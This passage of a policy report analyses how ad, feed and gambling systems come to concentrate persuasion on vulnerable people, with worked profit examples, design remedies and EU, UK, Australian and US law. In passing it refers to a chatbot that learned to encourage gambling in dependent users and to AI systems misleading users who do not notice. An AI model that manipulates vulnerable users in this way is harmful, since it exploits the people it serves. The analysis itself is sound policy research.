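The Act does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to anonymous totals in datasets they have defined in advance. Totals for all users would be of little use in the calculations above, which need totals for each group or records that researchers can link to a survey. Access has also been slow. In July 2026, nearly four years after the Act became law, the Commission gave X six months to carry out a plan for meeting its obligations on transparency and researcher access, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

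The Act also requires these companies to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of them. A company could include exposure ratios for different age groups in its assessment without revealing anything about individual users.

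Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it doesn't let them require a platform to run an experiment. They may be able to ask for the results of holdouts that the platform has already run. Otherwise, they can estimate exposure from its logs, but they need the company's cooperation to measure uplift and records from banks or sellers to measure losses.

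## Which design changes reduce the concentration, and what do they cost?

A company that measures an exposure ratio of 10 can lower it by capping the messages a group receives, changing the system's objective, withholding data from the system, or stopping promotion when someone seems to be in distress. All of these changes can cost the company money. Several also depend on knowing who is vulnerable, and the company could use that knowledge to target the same people.

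### Capping a group's exposure

In the earlier example, a seller had £50 to spend on messages to a pool of 10,000 people, a tenth of them vulnerable, and earned the most by sending all 1,000 messages to the vulnerable people. If a cap limits vulnerable people to 10% of the messages, the other 90% must go to people who cost 10p each to message instead of 5p, so the £50 buys only about 526 messages. About 53 go to vulnerable people and produce two sales, while the other 474 produce about five. Profit falls from £750 to about £87. The table compares this cap with looser ones.

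| Cap on vulnerable people's share of messages | Messages sent | Sent to vulnerable people | Exposure ratio | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | £750 |
| 50% | 667 | 333 | 5 | £283 |
| 20% | 556 | 111 | 2 | £128 |
| 10% | 526 | 53 | 1 | £87 |

Even the 50% cap costs the seller more than three fifths of its profit, so firms rarely adopt such caps voluntarily. A cap also reduces profit most where influence is most concentrated. If both groups bought at the same rate and cost the same to reach, influence would not be concentrated and a cap would cost the seller nothing.

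The 10% cap prevents about 38 sales to vulnerable people and costs the seller about £17.50 per sale prevented. If each of those sales would have harmed the buyer by more than £17.50, the cap does more good than it costs, leaving aside the extra sales to other people. But the seller bears the whole cost, and a rival without a cap could message the people the seller had left alone.

Competition may also explain why a recent limit on teenagers' social media use came from a court case. A consent judgment that took effect on 27 August gives Meta six months to start cutting teenagers off after two hours a day and locking them out overnight, and the limits tighten if rivals sign up (Rijo, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). According to *How will Meta's settlement impact social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), the agreement is meant to force other apps to adopt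 similar restrictions. In *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026), Meta called on both rivals to join it.

A time limit affects only heavy users. Teenagers in TikTok's own test averaged about 108 minutes a day, so a two-hour limit would not affect many of them. The limit also doesn't change what the feed shows during those two hours.

Limits on repetition can also fail to reduce the concentration. In the £50 example, a limit of one message per person would change nothing, because the seller has 1,000 messages and 1,000 vulnerable people to send them to.

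### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can control how much it spends on each group by running a separate campaign for each, with its own budget. Corpus and Koenecke tried this with the state agency described earlier, whose Google ads went more often to men when the campaign was optimized for clicks.

Google doesn't let advertisers target users without a gender label on their own, so a simple split into men and women would exclude them. To include them, the researchers alternated two pairs of campaigns for six weeks. Each pair had one campaign for men and one for women, with unlabelled users added to the men's campaign in the first pair and to the women's in the second. The researchers split the budget equally between the men's and women's campaigns.

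The table shows men's share of the click campaign, counting only users with a gender label.

| Targeting | Men's share of spending | Men's share of views |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original campaign, all users | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| One gender plus unlabelled users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Including unlabelled users left men's share of views almost unchanged, with a difference well within the margin of error. Excluding them worked better, but splitting the budget equally still didn't split views equally, because women cost more to reach. In the conversion campaign, targeting one gender at a time raised men's share from 48.6% to 52.6%, past an even split.

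Narrower targeting also raised the price per view, so the same money reached fewer people. Corpus and Koenecke present the version with unlabelled users as a middle ground between cost and skew. That description seems fair for cost, but there is only weak evidence that this version changed who saw the click campaign. The original campaigns ran from April to November and the split ones in January and February, so seasonal changes may have affected the comparison.

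An advertiser could split a budget by household income, which Google also estimates. But a seller who profits from reaching poor people has no reason to split it that way. In US ads for loans, housing and jobs, platforms don't let advertisers target demographic groups, so only the platform can make the correction.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's Variance Reduction System is the largest attempt by a platform to do this. Meta built it under the 2022 settlement described earlier, and it raises or lowers an advertiser's bids while the advertisement runs. Its measure of imbalance is

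variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's share of the advertisement's views|

A group's eligible share is its share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but men receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

The system reduced racial skew in the housing tests by Imana and colleagues described earlier. However, across 36 pairs of advertisements, switching it on cut the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. This "levelling down" is a poor result for a job advertisement, though it might be a good one for an advertisement for a harmful loan.

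The settlement's terms also leave room for evasion. They measure views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Meta has to keep racial variance below 10% for only 81% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and it can choose which ones. It could therefore exempt the largest 19%, which accounted for 79% of all views in a sample of political advertisements. Imana and colleagues show that the terms would allow this, but not that Meta did it.

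Some of the extra cost seems to come from Meta's method rather than from balancing itself. Four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, usually reached more people in each group than one $20 campaign under Meta's system. Corpus and Koenecke's results don't contradict this, because they compared splitting the budget with doing nothing to balance the audience.

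Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department approved, checked compliance using figures that Meta supplied. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since.

### Counting harm in the objective

Instead of limiting who gets the messages, a company can change what its system tries to maximise. One option is to subtract the customer's expected loss, so that the system ranks people by

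(expected revenue − cost of message − λ × customer's expected loss) ÷ cost of message

The weight λ (lambda) is 0 if the system ignores the customer's loss and 1 if it counts a pound lost by the customer the same as a pound earned by the seller.

Suppose each sale in the £50 example costs a vulnerable buyer £40 and anyone else £5. With λ at 1, a message to a vulnerable person scores −85p before dividing by its cost, and a message to someone else scores +5p. The seller therefore sends 500 messages, all to people who are not vulnerable, and earns £50. The seller switches abruptly when λ reaches about 0.44, and below that value vulnerable people still get every message.

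This works only if the system has a good measure of harm. Refunds and complaints are easy to count, but people who are ill or ashamed may never ask for their money back. If the records include only a quarter of vulnerable buyers' losses, the system counts a loss of £10 per sale instead of £40. Even with λ at 1, it then scores a pound spent on vulnerable people at £7 and a pound spent on others at 50p, so it goes back to targeting vulnerable people. Measuring regret has a similar weakness, because people who don't realise that a system has misled them, like some users in the Claude study, won't report any.

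A related idea is to have a second model check the first. *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025) reports a gambling focus group's suggestion that such a model could block offers linked to compulsive play. This is only a proposal. The judge filters described earlier, which were tried in chatbot training, sometimes removed obvious harm but let subtler harm through.

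### Using long-term or stated preferences

A company can also give more weight to what people say they want. In the earlier example of a teenager's feed, a sad video that she was likely to finish outranked a comedy clip that she was more likely to "like". The comedy clip ranks higher if a like counts more than about 2.2 times as much as finishing a video. The platform then loses some viewing, because she is less likely to finish comedy clips than sad videos.

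Another advantage of surveys is that they can count each person once. In the autoplay example, the feature annoyed nine users in ten, so a survey would probably have led the company to drop it. But if the feature had pleased nine users in ten and kept the tenth up all night, a survey would have led the company to keep it. Retention can mislead too, because compulsive users also come back.

Deliberate signals are also rare and easy to game, as Meta's chatbot experiment with "Love" reactions showed.

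Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance optimisation for housing, job and credit advertisements while keeping it for entertainment. The option would respect individual choice but, like Meta's "Show less" button, would help only those who use it.

### Withholding personal data

Withholding personal data from a chatbot probably does little to limit its influence, since tailoring messages added little to their persuasiveness in the experiments described earlier. Advertising systems depend more on personal data, so withholding it is more expensive. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate from their experiments that if Meta could optimise ads only for clicks, not purchases, the median cost of gaining an extra customer would rise by about 31%.

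Removing sensitive labels isn't enough, because other data can carry the same information. The part of Meta's Variance Reduction System that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measure of imbalance, but never an individual's race or gender. The system still corrected the racial skew of the hair product advertisement, so the summary probably contains enough information to create such a skew too.

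Under the 2022 settlement, Meta stopped offering its Special Ad Audience tool for housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department's summary. An audit that Imana and colleagues cite had found that demographic bias persisted in the tool despite measures required by an earlier settlement.

### Detecting distress in gambling

Stopping promotion when someone shows signs of distress requires a way to detect those signs. Gambling companies have many, partly because regulators in several European countries expect them to look for customers in trouble.

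Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, reviewed 31 academic studies of gambling-harm detectors, along with 11 company products. Most of the models identified harm that had already happened. Thirteen studies attempted a forecast, usually only for the following day. One evaluation cited in the review found that fewer than 1% of sports bettors ever crossed any of the risk thresholds it tested, far below most estimates of the share of online gamblers at risk.

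Companies' claims about how accurately their systems detect at-risk gamblers can't be compared. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) lists claims of over 80%, 87% and over 90%. The companies may define risk differently and test on different customers, and there is no shared dataset on which to run all the models.

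High accuracy can also mean very little. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 customers have a gambling problem, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 1,700 people, 900 of them by mistake. It classifies 89% of customers correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 90% correctly.

Some errors are unavoidable because an operator rarely knows what a customer can afford. Other failures have little to do with technology. In March 2025, Britain's gambling regulator fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly because a customer had staked £23,674 in 13 days without the firm identifying them as possibly at risk.

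### Why a detector can also be used for targeting

The same detector would be valuable to the seller in the £50 example. In the table, it is assumed to catch 80% of the vulnerable people and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else.

| Who gets the messages | Exposure ratio | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen people | 1 | £87 |
| Only people the detector flags | 4.7 | £265 |
| Only people it doesn't flag | 0.24 | £59 |

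The seller earns about four and a half times as much by using the detector to target people as by using it to protect them.

In gambling, marketing and player protection rely on much the same data. Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff reviewed 68 studies and found that payment records, such as the number and size of deposits, were among the best-supported signs of risk. Frequent large deposits also identify valuable customers. One focus group participant described using AI to find the "sweet spot" of deposit size that keeps a player depositing. Others expected that software that reads facial expressions would be used for both marketing and protection.

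Marionneau and colleagues describe Bet Buddy, whose system for sorting customers can be used both to intervene with people at risk and to send promotions. Another vendor, Xuvi, lets operators customise what counts as problematic behaviour. This doesn't show that any operator has targeted problem gamblers, but it does mean that companies that earn money from these customers' losses decide how to use the tools.

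Research on detectors has ties to the industry too. Five of the 31 studies declared industry funding, and another 12 declared no funding but reported industry connections. These ties make independent testing more important, though they don't make the results wrong.

### Separating the detector from marketing

One precaution is to deny the marketing team access to the detector. The team would send its planned list of recipients to a separate system, which would remove anyone at risk without revealing who was removed or why. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on sales would set the threshold for removal.

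Marketers might still identify flagged customers by checking who didn't receive an offer. The separate system could make this harder by also removing some unflagged customers at random. Those customers could also serve as the holdout described in the last section, which would let the company measure the effects of its promotions.

Separating the detector from the marketing system prevents the detector from making targeting worse. The marketing system could still learn on its own that people with certain deposit patterns respond to offers, so someone still has to measure who receives the promotions. Marionneau and colleagues are investigating a detector run by a regulator, which would remove the operator's control over the model. The regulator would still need the operator's data and a way to check that promotions had stopped.

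### Protecting everyone without detection

Some protections don't require anyone to identify vulnerable people. In the £50 example, choosing recipients at random brings the exposure ratio to 1 and leaves £87 of profit, as the 10% cap does. But random choice also prevents harmless targeting, such as showing football boots to people who play football. A cap would let the seller keep choosing the most likely buyers within each group.

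Deposit limits for all customers also remove the need to detect who is vulnerable, but they are hard to set. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that a strict limit disrupts many people who don't need it, while a loose one fails to protect many who do. A strict limit may also drive customers to other operators. Voluntary limits avoid this problem, but few people use them.

Operators could instead send promotions only to customers who ask for them. The Australian opt-out experiment described earlier is weak evidence that this would reduce betting.

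### Paternalism and the loss of useful offers

One objection to all these measures is that adults should be free to make their own choices, including bad ones. This objection is weaker against limits on promotion than against limits on purchases, because someone who doesn't receive a loan advertisement can still look for a loan. Limiting promotion also restores some choice to people a system has been steering towards a product. The two-hour limit on social media is more restrictive because it locks out teenagers who want to stay, but under Meta's judgment it applies only to minors.

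The 900 customers whom the gambling detector wrongly flagged as vulnerable would also lose offers they might have enjoyed, and some would resent the label. Such mistakes are easier to justify when the offer is a free bet than when it is a cheaper loan. Narrow limits can also work better than bans, as the payday lending study described earlier found for limits on repeat borrowing.

A cap that covered every kind of message would also block helpful messages. If 10% of people were in debt, a 10% cap would force a debt charity to send 90% of its messages to people without debts. Charities and public bodies can partly avoid this by reaching people offline. Corpus and Koenecke describe a health insurance campaign in Georgia that missed its enrolment target despite spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads. Outside auditors recommended working with libraries and faith groups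 instead.

It would be better to apply caps only to products that tend to leave vulnerable buyers worse off, but someone then has to decide which products those are. The payday lending evidence suggests that whether a loan leaves a customer worse off can differ between their first loan and their tenth.

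## What does the law forbid, and does it reach emergent targeting?

Suppose a regulator investigates the lender from the first section, which never asked for customers in debt but now sends them most of its messages. Laws based on effects, or that require companies to check for harm, can apply even if nobody intended this pattern. The pattern mostly falls outside laws that depend on consent or on the company knowing that a particular customer is vulnerable.

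### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. To apply it, a regulator has to establish that:

1. the system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation";
2. its objective or effect is to distort the behaviour of that person, or of someone in the same group;
3. the distortion is material;
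4. it causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second element covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour. It also need not have intended the harm, according to Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques also applies without intent. Recital 29 is more lenient where the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee. This would help the lender in its first month, but after three months of delivery reports it could hardly claim that the distortion was unforeseeable.

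The other elements are harder to prove. Debt could well count as an economic situation, since the recital gives extreme poverty as an example. Loneliness or a recent bereavement fits the list less easily. It is unclear whether a system "exploits" debt if it only sends truthful advertisements to the people who respond to them. The lender would point out that, under the recital, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

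A regulator has to show uplift to establish material distortion. An exposure ratio of 3 would not be enough, because the people in debt might have borrowed anyway. Significant harm may be easier to show for repeat borrowers than for someone who takes one loan, since the recital counts harm that builds up over time.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No public decision appears to have enforced Article 5(1)(b) yet, so it is unclear how a court would treat a case like the lender's.

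### Consent and the Sky Betting case

Data protection law often lets a company profile people and market to them if they consent. A British lawsuit tested whether a gambling addict can give that consent. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a customer of Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company put cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, which he said made him gamble and lose more.

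The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025. According to the Court of Appeal's summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the trial judge accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent. But she found that his gambling condition had compromised his autonomy, so he had not consented freely enough. She therefore found all the company's activities at issue unlawful.

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that the test of consent is objective. The company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what was in the customer's mind, and his individual vulnerability is irrelevant. The court also rejected an argument by the company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, that it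 should matter if a company knows its customer is a problem gambler.

The court wanted a rule that companies could follow. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, if consent required a truly autonomous decision, no company could be sure it had complied. But the judgment leaves two other arguments open, in remarks that don't bind later courts. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might not be "unambiguous". Using his data might also be unfair, a separate breach, if the company "knew or should have known" that something had compromised his ability to choose.

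The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's unfairness claims remain undecided. On 28 September 2026, the Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on some of his grounds. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists whether consent is purely objective as one of the issues, so the main ruling could still change.

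Consent does little to prevent emergent targeting under either court's test. Each of an operator's 10,000 customers could validly agree to marketing, and its system could still send most of it to the few who lose the most. The fairness argument is more promising because it depends on what the operator should have noticed. If only actual knowledge counted, an operator would face less legal risk if it had no system for detecting problem gambling.

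RTM would also have to show that the marketing caused his losses. A randomised holdout can estimate the average effect on a group of gamblers, but it can't show what one man would have done without the emails.

### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. It also bans them from using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, to target advertisements at anyone. Both bans apply whatever the platform intended, so they can prevent emergent targeting of the people they cover. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive if it reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, which might extend the second ban to some proxies for illness. But debt is not on the list of sensitive data, so neither ban protects the lender's adult customers.

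The Act's duties on very large platforms are broader. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors. A platform can breach this duty without intending harm.

The European Commission has used the Act against TikTok three times in 2026, each time with a preliminary finding that TikTok can contest:

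- In February, it objected to design features including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that constant new content could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless".
- In July, it found that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults, as Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) reports.
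- On 6 November, it found that the "For You" feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the harm as falling especially on minors and vulnerable adults.

The November finding comes closest to reaching emergent targeting. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned about harm from repetition, which a rule about banned content would not cover.

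The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work, since refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to the preferences users express. In the earlier example of a teenager's feed, giving no weight to finishing a video would cut the sad video's score to 0.1 and the comedy clip's to 1, so the comedy clip would come first.

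Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is, because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

TikTok may already have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had denied about 10% of its users design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose this group at random, comparing it with other users would show what the changes achieved. The comparison would also show the ethical problem with a holdout group that is denied a protection instead of an advertisement.

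Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomes the case but criticises the Act's slow enforcement. The "For You" investigation took about two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. Platforms write their own risk assessments, and regulators must then prove them inadequate without clear standards to measure them against. Dittmer wants binding design rules and would make companies prove that they comply.

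### What the proposed EU laws would add

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The table applies four of the proposed Act's articles to the lender, based on descriptions in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and by critics of the proposal.

| Article | What it would do | Would it stop the lender's pattern? |
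|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | Only if the design of its website or app is manipulative |
| 12 | Ban advertisements targeted by profiling at known minors, or using sensitive data | No, because the customers are adults and debt is not sensitive data |
| 13 | Ban harmful personalised prices for people the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable | No, although it could limit what the lender charges |
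| 17 | Require an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling | No |

For Articles 12 and 13, a trader "knows" that someone is a minor or vulnerable only if it has "reasonable certainty", and it doesn't have to collect more data to find out. In the last section's example, only 47% of the customers flagged by the gambling detector had a gambling problem. An operator could therefore say that it was not reasonably certain about any of them, while knowing that about half had a problem. Emergent targeting shows up in figures for groups, so a test of what a company knows about each individual can miss it.

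The Commission had considered going further. In its 2025 consultation, it named advertising that exploits personal problems, money trouble or negative mental states (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves that ban out (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

The proposal does widen the current directive's definition of a vulnerable consumer, by adding misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. The wider definition would bring the law closer to the situational accounts in the first section. It could cover a recent widower, but might still exclude someone who is merely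 tired and short of money.

The existing directive can apply to effects that nobody intended. If a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. A lender with delivery reports could foresee many such effects. But authorities still have to show that the practice is unfair, and sending many honest advertisements to people in debt may not be unfair.

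Critics also object to making users turn off attention-maximising features themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to let people opt in. Because the features are hard to resist, the people who most need to turn them off may be the least likely to do so.

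The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would set stronger defaults for children. It would ban designs that are "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use by minors. Its protections would also cover AI companions and general chatbots, and Galissaire explains that they would apply to every user unless the provider has established that the person is over 18. A provider therefore could not avoid them by not knowing a user's age. According to Martin, the Act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

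Neither proposal is law yet. Both need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and the Digital Fairness Act would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

### Gambling limits in Australia and Britain

Australia's Gambling Reform Act 2026 bans operators from sending inducements, such as bonus bets, directly to at-risk customers. According to the Australian Government, the Act received royal assent on 26 August 2026 and most of it starts on 1 January 2027. The ban on inducements and a register that lets people opt out of betting advertisements will start later, once preparatory work is complete.

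The ban could reach emergent targeting, because it would not depend on whether a person or software chose the at-risk customer. Its effect will depend largely on how regulators define "at-risk" and whether operators can recognise those customers, which current detectors do unreliably. The opt-out register avoids the need to define or recognise at-risk customers, but it protects only people who sign up.

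The reforms are narrower than a 2023 parliamentary inquiry recommended. DLA Piper's *Australia's new gambling advertising reforms* (2026) notes that the inquiry wanted to phase out all online gambling advertising within three years. Under the package the government announced in April, platforms can still show online gambling advertisements to adults who are logged in and have not opted out. A platform could therefore direct most of these advertisements to the adults most likely to bet.

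Britain has limited the size of bets instead. Since April 2025, the maximum stake on online slots has been £5 per spin for adults, and since May 2025 it has been £2 for 18- to 24-year-olds. These limits reduce possible losses but not exposure. At ten spins a minute, if the operator keeps 5% of stakes, a player betting the maximum would lose an average of £150 an hour at £5 a spin and £60 an hour at £2. The lower limit protects a group that may be more at risk, and operators can apply it using only age, which they already check.

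Stake limits may do little for people in deprived areas, though. In the 2018–19 accounts described earlier, gaming customers in the most deprived areas staked about £1 at a time on average. A £5 limit would mostly affect people who stake more than that, and would not stop someone from losing a lot of money over many £1 spins.

### Duties to check for harm

Britain's Consumer Duty comes closer than any of these laws to requiring a company to measure unequal harm. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders and other financial firms, introduced it in July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers and avoid causing foreseeable harm. They must also monitor whether some groups, such as vulnerable customers, get worse outcomes than others.

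Under this duty, the lender would have to check how customers in debt fared and act if they were coming to foreseeable harm, even if it had never targeted them. But the duty sets no maximum burden ratio, and it doesn't apply to casinos or social media companies. Customers also can't sue under it, so its effect depends on the regulator and on complaints to an ombudsman.

The regulator had already capped the price of payday loans in January 2015. Like stake limits, the cap works without identifying anyone as vulnerable. Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8% of the loan per day, and the total cost can't exceed the amount borrowed. A two-week loan of £300 can cost at most £33.60 if repaid on time. In 2017, the regulator estimated that its rules were saving 760,000 borrowers £150 million a year, or about £200 each.

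In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. This test doesn't require intent. The lender's best defence would be that borrowers could have refused the loan. The payday lending study described earlier would support that defence, since most borrowers predicted their repeat borrowing fairly accurately. But they were also willing to pay for help to stop, which suggests that people can't always easily avoid a cost they foresee.

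State laws on companion chatbots set narrower duties. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users they are talking to a machine. California's also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It also allows people who have been harmed to sue.

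These rules apply whether or not anyone intended the chatbot's behavior, but they mainly address suicidal crises. A chatbot that learned to encourage gambling in dependent users, like the one in the 2% experiment, could comply with the rules and still do harm, because those users never mentioned suicide.

### Lawsuits over social media design

American lawsuits address harm after it has happened. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta, which the company is appealing, showed that a jury can hold a platform responsible for its design. Most of the later test cases have ended without a verdict. Stan (2026), in *TikTok settles second addiction case*, reports that TikTok followed YouTube in settling with a Florida teenager before a trial in July. Another trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, was due to begin in Los Angeles in November. According to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are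 Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, TikTok and YouTube settled weeks beforehand, Meta at the end of October, and Snap, which makes Snapchat, on 2 November.

The terms of these settlements are confidential. The plaintiffs may get money sooner, but the public learns less about what the companies knew, and no jury decides whether engagement-based ranking caused the harm. Meta's $17 billion agreement with the states also ended a trial early. AP's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been expected to testify.

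The plaintiffs in the November case alleged that the companies had deliberately made their products addictive, but negligence law doesn't require intent. A company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen and failed to take reasonable care to prevent, which could include harm from a system that learned on its own to retain unwell users. Each plaintiff still has to prove that the design caused her illness, so she faces the same problem of proof as RTM.

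Damages could also change what a system optimises. In the earlier advertising example, charging for harmful sales changed who received the messages only once the charges nearly cancelled the extra profit. A continuing risk of being sued over each harmed user might have this effect, but one large settlement won't if it costs the company the same whatever its feed shows next year.

### Do these rules go too far?

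CIPL (2026), a think tank whose members are mostly companies, argues that consumer rules based on categories such as age or health would overlap with EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act and create legal uncertainty. This is a fair point about health data and minors, which those laws protect, but a weaker one about people in debt or grief, whom neither law lists.

Rules can also affect competition. In Banchio and colleagues' model of social media platforms, limiting harmful content makes the dominant platform safer, which benefits its users but also makes it more likely that everyone will join it. Banning children from social media could protect some adults. Suppose half of a platform's 1,000 users would leave over harmful content, but only 20 of its 200 children would. Without the children, 60% of users would leave instead of 50%, which gives the platform a stronger reason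 to limit such content.

In gambling and lending, the main objection is that strict rules will push people towards unlicensed sellers, who offer no protection. The evidence from payday lending is fairly reassuring, since the regulator's 2017 review found no sign that rejected applicants were more likely to use illegal lenders. This may not apply to gambling, because it is hard to borrow from a loan shark by accident, but an unlicensed casino is easy to find online and may look much like a licensed one.

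Licensed operators' accounts can't show whether a limit has reduced gamblers' losses or only moved them to unlicensed sites. If the heaviest losers move to an unlicensed site, the licensed operator's burden ratio falls even though they may be losing more. Bank records could show the difference, as long as payments to both kinds of site were identifiable.
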